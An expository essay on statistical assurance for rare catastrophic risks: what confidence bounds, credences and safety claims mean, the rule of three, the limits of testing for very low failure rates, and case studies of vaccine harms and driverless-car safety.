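# Statistical Assurance for Rare Catastrophic Events: Confidence Statements and Claims of Safety

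## How does a confidence statement differ from a claim of safety?

Statistical assurance uses test results and operating records to support conclusions about how often a system will fail. Regulators, engineers and doctors rely on it to decide whether a new aircraft, reactor or drug may go into service. It works well for failures that happen often enough to count. Rare catastrophes are harder to assess because the records usually contain no example of the event, and a single occurrence may leave nobody able to recover.

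Three statements common in such decisions sound alike but mean very different things: "the treatment is 95% effective", "we are 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand" and "the technology is safe". Suppose an implant stops epileptic seizures with a small electrical pulse, but a rare fault can make the pulse strong enough to kill the wearer.

"95% effective" means that people with the implant have 95% fewer seizures than similar people without it. It is false if the true reduction is, say, 80%. Deaths from the fault have little effect on whether it is true, since an implant could prevent nearly all seizures and still kill one wearer in a hundred.

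The confidence statement about the fault means that the company ran a test that would seldom turn out so well if the implant killed at least one wearer in a thousand each year. If the true rate were two in a thousand, the bound would be wrong, but the statement could still be true because the method allows for some wrong bounds. The statement would be false if the test or the calculation were flawed, for example if the company had overlooked some of the deaths.

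The claim that a technology is safe can be wrong in two ways. The risk may be higher than people think, or, even if they know the risk exactly, it may be higher than they should accept.

### Five kinds of statement

People who discuss the implant's fault could be making any of five kinds of statement.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | "The implant kills about 1 wearer in 5,000 a year." | A true rate well above or below that |
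| Upper bound at a confidence level | "We are 95% confident that it kills fewer than 1 in 1,000 a year." | A method that errs more often than one time in twenty |
| Credence | "I am 95% sure that it kills fewer than 1 in 1,000 a year." | Evidence that the speaker should be less sure |
| Claim of impossibility | "The battery cannot deliver a fatal pulse." | One way in which it can |
| Claim of acceptability | "This risk is low enough to take." | A higher risk, or a good reason to demand a lower one |

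A point estimate is a single best guess, and it does not show how reliable that guess is. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on software testing, gives the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.003, which does not by itself show how confident anyone can be that the true rate exceeds 0.001. Suppose an early version of the implant killed 3 of its first 1,000 wearers in a year. If its true rate were one in a thousand, there would still be about an 8% chance of at least 3 deaths. If 300 of 100,000 wearers died, the estimate would be the same, but chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

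An upper bound has the opposite weakness, because people read it as an estimate. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that such a bound comes from not seeing something that a larger risk would have produced. The bound is compatible with any smaller risk, including zero.

Claims of impossibility rest on theory, not on counts of events. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They argued from physical principles that it would not, and their analysis contained no probability. Yet Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly attached one later. By this account, he said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. When Kent inquired in 2000, the physicist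 Hans Bethe replied through an intermediary that the analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, and suggested that Compton had made the number up.

### What 95% confidence means

Suppose 3,000 people wear the implant for a year and none dies from the fault. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no deaths from it would be slightly less than 5%, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. The company may therefore report 95% confidence in a bound of one in a thousand. The usual shortcut, three divided by the number of failure-free trials, gives the same bound. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) define confidence in a failure rate this way in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, and describe its meaning as "radically different" from that of a 95% probability that the rate is low.

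The 95% in a confidence statement describes how reliable the method is over many uses. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, justified them on the grounds that a 95% method, used repeatedly with its assumptions holding each time, gives a wrong answer at most one time in twenty in the long run. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list as a common error the belief that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. To calculate that kind of probability, an analyst has to add a prior distribution, which describes how likely the various possible values were before the data came in.

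The share of certified designs that are dangerous depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a regulator puts 1,000 different implant designs through the same test. In 900 of them the fault kills just over one wearer in a thousand each year, and in the other 100 it practically never kills. About 45 of the dangerous designs will get through the year without a death, along with all 100 of the good ones. The method has produced 45 wrong bounds in 1,000 uses, which is within its promised error rate. But of the 145 designs that now carry a certificate, 45 are dangerous, or nearly a third. If only 10 of the original 1,000 had been dangerous, the certificate would be wrong for about one certified design in 2,000. The regulator cannot tell from the test result which of these situations applies.

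Lee (2026) disputes this strict reading in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, comparing the interval with a patient who tests positive for influenza. The patient either has influenza or does not, but the doctor can still sensibly say there is an 81% chance that they have it. Lee argues that statisticians may talk about a single interval in the same way if they make clear what they mean by probability. This seems right as a point about language, but it helps little with the implant, because the doctor's 81% depends on the assumption that 10% of such patients have influenza. If only 1% did, the chance after the same positive test would be about 27%. For a new technology there is often no equivalent of that 10%, or none that people agree on.

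Even the guarantee about long-run error depends on assumptions. The 3,000 people in the trial must resemble future customers, the implants on sale must match those tested, and doctors must recognise deaths caused by the fault. The 95% figure does not account for the chance that any of these assumptions is wrong.

### How much risk the other 5% can hold

Now suppose an engineer does mean a credence. After studying the design, the engineer is 95% sure that the implant is safe, meaning that the annual risk of death is at most one in a million. How much risk should a wearer expect?

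It depends almost entirely on how bad things could be if the engineer is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, multiply the claimed risk by the credence that the claim is true, multiply the worst plausible risk by the credence that it is false, and add the two. If the worst plausible risk for the implant is one in a hundred, the sum is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

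or about one in 2,000. That is 500 times the engineer's figure, and practically all of it comes from the 5%. Further work to show that a sound implant kills only one wearer in a billion would leave the answer where it is. The example in Bishop and colleagues is on the scale of aviation: 99% credence in a failure probability of one in a billion, with one in a thousand as the worst case, gives about one in 100,000. They also mention the assessor who trusts no upper limit except certain failure. For that assessor the implant's risk would be about one in twenty.

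These calculations give an upper limit on the risk a cautious person should expect, and they are only as reliable as the worst case they are based on. They still show that being "95% sure it is safe" can leave a frightening amount of risk.

### Chance and uncertainty

The figure of one in 2,000 also obscures how far apart the two possible outcomes are. Among a million wearers, there will be about one death a year if the engineer is right, and there may be 10,000 if the engineer is wrong. Neither outcome is close to the 500 deaths a year that the figure seems to imply. The doubt is about a design that all the implants share, so it does not average out over the wearers.

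Specialists call the two components aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) defines aleatory uncertainty as due to random variation and epistemic uncertainty as due to imperfect knowledge. Chance determines which wearers a known fault will kill, but whether the fault is common or rare is a fact about the design that nobody has yet established. The statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates the difference with a coin in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. Before the flip, "50–50" describes chance. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, people still say "50–50", but only because they don't know the result.

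*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that better information reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. The boundary between them can move. Deaths among implant wearers may look random until an engineer traces them to damp in one factory, so *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis. It also questions whether the analysis has the right frame at all. A flawless study of the implant's battery could still miss a danger from radio interference that no one had thought to include.

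A single probability can hide this difference, sometimes dangerously. Balch and colleagues examined how satellite operators calculate the chance of a collision from imprecise tracking data. Say the best estimate is that two satellites will miss each other by five times their combined radius. As the tracking error grows from a low level, the calculated chance of collision rises to about 1.5%, then falls. With an error of fifty times the combined radius, it is only about one in 5,000, because the calculation now spreads the probability over a huge region of space. One NASA group counted an encounter as high risk above roughly one in 2,300, so poor enough data could take an encounter out of that class even if the satellites' paths were the same. The low figure is a fair account of belief, since people who hardly know where two objects are have little reason to expect them to meet. But an operator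 who reads it as evidence of a miss has made a mistake, and an assessor could make the same one about an implant that few people have studied.

Still, ignorance does not justify waiting. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) counts the first atomic explosion as a risk to humanity, even though physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. People at the time could not be sure of this and had to decide based on what they knew.

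### The parts of a claim of safety

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The guide advises drafters to avoid "safe" as an adjective where they can, because readers take it as a promise of no risk. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

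A full claim that the implant is safe has several parts, any of which can be wrong even if the others are right. It might say that, for adults who use the implant as prescribed, the chance that a faulty pulse kills the wearer within a year is below one in 100,000, provided that the implants on sale match those in the trial. It might also say that the regulator has set one in 100,000 as the limit and that each wearer has agreed to the risk.

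The event may be defined too narrowly, as when a claim about deaths leaves out wearers who survive with severe brain damage. The length of exposure and the number of people exposed matter just as much. An annual risk of death of one in a thousand becomes about 3% over thirty years, and among a million wearers it means about 1,000 deaths a year. Evidence must support the bound, and it does so only if its assumptions hold.

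The threshold does not come from the data. To check whether a bound is enough by itself, Kent proposes supposing that the true risk equals the bound and asking whether you would still go ahead. A regulator who would not permit 1,000 deaths a year cannot approve the implant on a bound of one in a thousand alone, however high the confidence level, and would need other arguments that the risk is lower. Kent devised the check for bounds on the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, and recommends that people agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes the experiment.

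Some industries set limits on the acceptable probability of failure. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that no major regulatory framework for AI defines acceptable risk numerically. They propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability, which is a value judgement, and that engineers then test whether the upper bound on a system's failure probability falls below it. This division of labour is sensible because it stops a technical result from settling a question of values unnoticed.

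There is also good reason to doubt that one threshold could suit every case. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, points out that people accept courses of action, with their risks and benefits, rather than risks in isolation, and that the same person may accept a larger risk for a larger benefit. Fischhoff therefore wants a technology to offer an acceptable balance to every person it affects, and contrasts a worker who chooses to live beside a plant for the cheap housing with a child whose parents cannot afford to leave. The wearer of the implant accepts the danger in return for relief from seizures. If the pulse could also stop a stranger's pacemaker, the stranger would bear a risk without any benefit, and the wearer's consent would not cover it.

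### Terminal outcomes

When a claim of safety proves wrong, the remedy for most products is to investigate the failure and improve the next version. This works only if someone survives the failure.

Bostrom divides risks into endurable and terminal ones. Those affected by an endurable risk can recover or find ways to cope, while a terminal risk destroys them or cripples them for good. Death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison are terminal for a person, and genocide is terminal for a people. A terminal outcome, or ruin, is thus one after which the person, system or society affected cannot recover or try again.

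An outcome can be terminal for one person but not for a larger group. A fatal pulse is terminal for the wearer but endurable for medicine as a whole, because doctors report the death, the company recalls the implant, and other patients benefit from what the engineers find. If everyone in an isolated community wore the implant and one faulty software update triggered every device at once, no one there would survive to learn from the failure. An outcome that was terminal for humanity would also leave no outsiders to learn from it, which is why Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for such risks and that precautions have to come before the first failure.

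A regulator who certifies hundreds of implants can tolerate a 95% confidence method, which errs one time in twenty, because reports of deaths will expose many of the wrong certificates and the regulator can withdraw them. If a failure would kill everyone, there may be no one left to withdraw the first wrong certificate.

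## What does a record without a catastrophe show?

A failure-free record is a number of trials, hours or uses in which the feared event did not happen. Surgeons cite such records for new operations, engineers for control software, and AI developers for models that gave no dangerous answer to a set of test questions. A failure-free record limits how large the risk can be, and the limit takes a few lines to derive.

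### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the implant's fault kills a wearer within a year. Each wearer escapes with probability 1 − p, so if the wearers' fates are independent, all n of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

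p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. Doctors needed it because the usual approximate formula calculates the margin of error from the observed rate, and so gives a margin of zero when that rate is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that such approximate methods do not work when a study finds no adverse events, and that these studies commonly reported no confidence interval.

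Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, made the same point to surgeons. They examined published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. The approximation is good even for small series. After 20 operations without an injury, it gives an upper bound of 15%, and the exact formula gives 14%.

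The same method gives bounds for other cases. For 99% confidence, the right-hand side becomes 0.01, whose logarithm is about −4.6, so the bound is 4.6/n. If one wearer has died, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one death as well as the chance of none:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

For large n the solution is about 4.7/n, so one death among 3,000 wearers would raise the 95% bound from one in 1,000 to about one in 630.

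Turned round, these formulas give the number of trials that a target requires.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Trials with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

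Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more trials, but tightening the target from one in a million to one in a billion requires a thousand times as many. If each trial is an hour of operation, 3 billion trials take about 342,000 years.

### What the bound leaves open

A technology whose true risk equals the target still has a one in twenty chance of passing the test. Technologies safer than the target also often fail. An implant that kills one wearer in 3,000, a third of the target risk of one in 1,000, has only a 37% chance of getting through a trial of 3,000 wearers without a death. It would have a 95% chance of passing only if its true risk were nearly sixty times lower than the target.

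A longer clean record gives a smaller upper bound on the risk, even when the risk itself is the same. A surgeon with 50 clean operations has a bound of 6%, and one with 500 has a bound of 0.6%. This is no evidence that the second surgeon is ten times safer, since the two may be equally good and differ only in how many operations they have done.

Treating the bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the example of a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make tissues show up on a scan. The standard agent was known to cause a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new one had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But if the two agents were equally risky, 167 patients in a row would escape a reaction about 78% of the time. A hospital that took 1.8% as an estimate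 of the new agent's risk would reject it without good reason. Adopting it because the observed rate was zero would be equally unjustified.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that anyone who needs an actual probability should start from a prior distribution. They first tried priors meant to express ignorance. The choice among these hardly matters in most problems, but it matters a great deal when the data contain no reactions. One common choice again puts the 95% limit for the new agent at 1.8%, while others bring it as close to zero as one likes.

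Winkler and colleagues then tried a prior based on knowledge of the old agent, with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 clean cases, the average risk fell to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%. Much of this drop comes from the shape of the curve they fitted to the two original judgements, which puts more than half its weight on risks below one in a hundred million. A doctor could make both judgements without believing that the risk is probably that low.

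An upper bound is not always cautious, either, because overstating a test's false positive rate understates the chance that a baby who tests positive is ill. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 4,300 on the false positive rate. Using that bound as the rate makes the chance that she had the disorder about 2%, whereas Winkler and colleagues calculated about 5% from their best assessment of the test.

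Adding up the upper bounds for ten components also distorts the answer, because the total would be right only if all ten were near their worst plausible values at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this compounding makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

At the other extreme, some records are too short to help. After one or two trials without a catastrophe, 3/n is more than 100%, and the exact formula gives bounds of 95% and 78%, which are hardly more useful. For an event that could happen only once, there are no earlier trials, so the bound is 100%. Any reassurance has to come from theory or from experience of something similar.

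### One in a billion

Aviation's target for critical functions, one failure in a billion hours, is far beyond what testing can establish. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system runs for about 10 billion hours before it fails.

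| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are average waiting times for one failure in a system that just meets the requirement. A failure-free record would have to be three times as long to support the target with 95% confidence, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

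When developers find a fault in testing, they fix it, and the program improves. Reliability-growth models are meant to account for this improvement by fitting a curve to the failures seen so far and extending it to the repaired program. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, it would meet the target after 23 repairs.

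But developers have to find a bug before they can fix it, and later bugs appear more and more rarely. Under the model, the 23rd would appear about once in 100 trillion inputs, an average wait of 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures depend on the optimistic assumption that a trend seen in the first few repairs continues all the way to the target.

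Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, defend a target of one failure in a billion hours as sensible by counting hours across a whole fleet. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. If a critical function fails once in a billion hours, there is about a 9% chance that it will ever bring down one of these aircraft. If it fails once in 10 million hours, the fleet should expect nine crashes from that cause alone. Yet even if the fleet completed its entire service life without such a crash, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 30 million hours, more than thirty times the target rate.

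Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the near future. They supposed that the assessor knows nothing beforehand and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. A system with failure rate r gets through t0 hours with probability e^(−r × t0), so a clean record counts in favour of low rates and against high ones. Averaging over the rates, weighted in this way, gives the chance of surviving a further t hours:

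t0 / (t0 + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An assessor would need 990 failure-free hours to be 99% sure that the next ten will also be failure-free, and about a billion to bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion.

The even odds depend on the prior, and Winkler and colleagues' warning about priors meant to express ignorance applies here too. Another standard prior, which favours low failure rates somewhat more, gives about 71% instead of 50%. This difference matters little at the scale of aviation, where the record is too short by a factor of thousands or more. Someone who starts with good reasons to expect a very reliable system may fairly end up more confident, but that confidence comes mostly from those reasons.

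### The conditions for a valid record

All these figures assume that the trials resemble repeated tosses of one coin. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out what this requires. The system must stay the same, so that its chance of failure does not change, and it must meet the same mix of conditions in future as it did in the record. The result of one trial must not depend on the results of others, and someone must notice every failure.

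Missed failures raise the bound on the true failure rate. If doctors recognise only half of the deaths that the implant causes, 3,000 wearers without a recognised death support a bound of one in 1,000 on recognised deaths, and about two in 1,000 on all deaths it causes.

A change to the system can invalidate its whole record. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, contrast a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had each fault repaired. Neither has a known fault at the end, but only the first has a clean record. They also write that the mathematics requires a record with no failures at all. This is too strict, because a test with one failure still gives a bound of 4.7/n. A test can continue after a failure if the system stays as it was. Once the developers repair the system, it is a new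 one, and they need a reason to count the old hours towards it.

The choice of when to stop also matters, because an ordinary bound holds for a number of trials fixed in advance. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* explains that stopping when the results first look good enough raises the error rate. If a company's implant killed one wearer in 1,000, and the company repeated its 3,000-person trial after every failure without changing the design, it would have about an even chance of getting a trial with no deaths within 14 attempts. A regulator who saw only that trial would be badly misled. Some methods remain valid whenever the tester stops, but they require somewhat more trials.

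Representative conditions are probably the hardest requirement to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the past mix, not just similar. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its critical job. The developer's records contain no such episodes because nobody thought them relevant to normal use. If a customer's setting matches those records in every way except that the combination occasionally occurs, the software will occasionally fail, however many failure-free hours the developer has logged.

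In another of their cases, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that the software did not use them. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. The signals had been available during every earlier hour of operation, and the developer did not know that the software depended on them.

A date error shows how one broken assumption can invalidate a bound. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February and is started on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020, it has run for 35,040 hours without failing. The rule of three gives a 95% bound of about one failure in 11,700 hours, which implies at most a 0.2% chance of failure on the following day, even though the program is certain to fail that day.

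More copies would have made the bound more misleading. With 10,000 copies running over the same four years, the record would have grown to 350 million clean hours and the bound would have shrunk to about one in 117 million hours. All 10,000 copies would still have failed together because they shared a calendar, so for this fault they amounted to a single trial. For the same reason, running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about faults that appear in the second hour.

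Daniels and Tudor take such cases as grounds for rejecting failure rates for software entirely. They argue that metal parts wear out and corrode, whereas a program is either right or wrong for a given input every time. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that programs fail in this repeatable way, but argue that failure is still a matter of chance because nobody knows when a bad input will arrive. Official standards also differ. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a table of the clean hours needed for each level of reliability. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, warns that developing a program to a given level does not justify assigning it a failure rate.

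Ladkin and Littlewood seem right about the principle, since unpredictable inputs can make even a perfectly repeatable program fail at random times. In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a customer who has run an operating system for about 100 million hours without a failure, which is more than their own table requires for the reliability the customer needs. They still reject the customer's claim to that reliability, because they cannot see how anyone could show that future inputs will match past ones.

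### What reduces the number of trials

Systems that act rarely can need much less testing time. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a short mission gives it hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. A protection system that acts once a day has far fewer. Butler and Finelli calculate that if testers could run ten of these once-a-day inputs a second, the expected time to the first failure for the one-in-a-billion mission would fall from more than a million years to about 16 months. They doubt that many real systems would benefit, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check whether each answer is correct.

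Engineers have also tried to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts. Three teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version errs once in a million runs and the errors are independent, two versions will err on the same run about three times in a trillion. Testers could confirm the first rate in a few million runs and calculate the second from it.

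The problem is the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program through a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than independence would predict. People tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Testing may not reveal this dependence. If two versions out of three failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An analyst who took this as proof of independence could understate the risk by a factor of about 300. Several versions may still be better than one. According to Daniels and Tudor, Hatton's later analysis of the same experiment found that three versions with a majority vote were five to nine times more reliable than a single version. That gain is worthwhile, but far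 smaller than the factor of thousands or more that independence would predict.

Proof allows a larger reduction in testing. For some programs, software tools can prove mathematically that no input in a certain range causes a failure, so testers need to sample only the remaining cases. Suppose these unproved cases make up a fraction w of those that arise in use, and the program fails in a fraction q of the unproved cases. Its overall failure probability is then w × q. To show that this is below a target T, testers must show that q is below T/w. By the rule of three, that takes 3w/T trials without a failure among the unproved cases, compared with 3/T without the proof, so the proof reduces the number of trials by a factor of 1/w.

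For a target of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* gives these figures:

| Share of cases left unproved | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| One in a thousand | 3 million |
| One in a million | 3,000 |

If the unproved share of cases is itself below one in a billion, no sampling is necessary, but a proof that covers 90% of cases still leaves 300 million trials to run.

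The method needs fewer trials only if the tester can generate the unproved cases deliberately. A tester who drew cases at random from ordinary use would need about 3 billion draws to get 3 million from the unproved thousandth. The paper illustrates the method with a simple safety monitor. A single automatic proof shows that the monitor gives the right answer for all readings below 50, which make up 99.4% of the readings it receives. The tester then samples only from the rest, where each trial provides as much evidence as 176 trials drawn from ordinary use.

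The figures for the one-in-a-billion target come from calculation, and the paper's experiments are on a smaller scale. In the most favourable experiments, the combined method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than sampling alone. The method could handle 126 of the 601 programs in a standard test collection, and it found the exact failure rate for 59 of them. The other 475 were excluded for reasons such as unsupported features, run-time errors or taking too long. A flight-control system is much more complicated than most of these programs.

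The calculation also assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs in use. If the unproved cases occur ten times as often as expected, the program could fail ten times as often as the bound implies, even though the proof is sound and no trial failed.

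## Why does proof of average benefit say little about rare catastrophe?

Developers often know much more about a technology's benefits than about its worst risks. A trial or a few years of use can establish the technology's average effect over many uses to within a few percentage points without producing any example of a rare disaster.

### A vaccine trial

Suppose a company gives a new vaccine to 20,000 people and a placebo to another 20,000. Over the following months, 200 people in the placebo group catch the disease, against 10 in the vaccine group. The vaccine's efficacy, the share of illness it prevents, is therefore

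1 − 10/200 = 95%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 98%, so nobody could reasonably doubt that the vaccine works.

Suppose also that the vaccine killed nobody in the trial. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its risk of death is 3/20,000, or about one in 6,700. If a government then vaccinated 100 million people, a risk at that bound would mean 15,000 deaths.

The two results differ so much because the efficacy estimate is based on 210 illnesses and the bound on deaths is based on zero deaths. A bound of one in a million would require 3 million vaccinated people with no deaths among them.

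The trial does not even show that the vaccine saves more lives than it takes. If the disease kills 1% of those who catch it, preventing 190 illnesses saves about two lives among 20,000 people, or one life per 10,500 people. The upper bound on the rate of deaths from the vaccine is higher than that. People who trust the vaccine to save lives overall may well be right, but they are relying partly on other knowledge, such as how similar vaccines have behaved.

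Harms from the vaccine are much harder to identify when the same harms also occur without it. Suppose one person in 1,000 would have a stroke during the trial anyway, or about 20 people in each group. If the vaccine causes a stroke in one person in 6,700, it adds three strokes to its group. But even if the vaccine caused none, chance alone would give its group at least three more strokes than the other group about a third of the time.

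To have an 80% chance of detecting this excess at 95% confidence, the company would need about 590,000 people in each group. For the same chance of detecting an excess one-tenth as large, it would need about 55 million in each group. The required trial size grows faster than the excess shrinks because the number of extra strokes grows in proportion to the size of the trial, while the chance variation in natural strokes grows with its square root.

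### Two harms that emerged in wide use

In August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants on placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Even if the vaccine had no effect on the risk of intussusception, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time.

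By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, doctors had reported 15 cases to the national system for vaccine side effects. Even these were hard to interpret. About one American infant in 2,000 develops the condition each year without any vaccine, so the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expected 14 to 16 cases by chance in the week after a dose. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination.

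The CDC recommended a pause and compared 429 infants who had developed the condition with 1,763 who had not. Three to 14 days after the first dose, the risk was about 22 times the normal level. The CDC estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants.

Regulators had to weigh these cases against a disease that put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year but killed a few dozen at most. Even at the higher rate, vaccinating all 4 million infants born in a year would have caused fewer than 900 cases of intussusception. The vaccine would therefore have prevented more hospital admissions than it caused, yet the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation in October 1999 and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market. The case for the vaccine was far stronger in poorer countries, where rotavirus killed roughly half a million children a year, but it never came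 into general use there.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, large enough to reveal a risk like RotaShield's. Neither trial showed an increase in risk, but later monitoring detected one of between one in 100,000 and one in 20,000. American regulators kept both vaccines in use.

The second case is the COVID-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which use a modified adenovirus to carry a coronavirus gene into cells. Rarely, they provoke an immune reaction that causes dangerous blood clots, often in the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Britain recorded about 15 cases per million first doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the United States recorded about 4 per million doses of Johnson & Johnson's.

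AstraZeneca's American trial vaccinated about 21,600 people. At the British rate, it had only a 28% chance of including at least one case. Johnson & Johnson's trial included one, in a young man. The company paused the trial in October 2020, found no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible, and resumed it.

Doctors in several European countries spotted the pattern in early 2021 because clots with a low platelet count are so unusual. In Norway, about 130,000 people had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, and five of them, all health workers, fell ill within ten days of vaccination. Laboratories then found platelet-activating antibodies in such patients, which explained how the vaccine could cause the clots. If the vaccine had caused the same number of ordinary leg clots, which are common, doctors might not have noticed.

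Regulators compared the risk of clots with the risk from COVID-19, which rises steeply with age. The Winton Centre at Cambridge University estimated both for AstraZeneca's vaccine over 16 weeks with low infection rates. Among 100,000 people in their twenties, the vaccine would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care and cause 1.1 serious clotting cases. Among 100,000 people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 clotting cases.

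An average over all ages would have favoured the vaccine and hidden the reversal among the young. Britain offered a different vaccine to people under 30, and later to those under 40. Denmark and Norway, which had relatively few infections and other vaccines available, stopped using AstraZeneca's altogether. The United States paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases in 6.8 million doses and resumed it ten days later with a warning.

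### Driverless cars and deaths

Road deaths are rare enough per mile to cause the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

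This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If driverless cars instead had a death rate 20% below human drivers' rate, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence. If their death rate were only 5% lower, they would have to drive 215 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so demonstrating an improvement would take only 161 million miles if the injury rate were 20% lower.

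Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to settle the question about injuries. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
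| Crashes with any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

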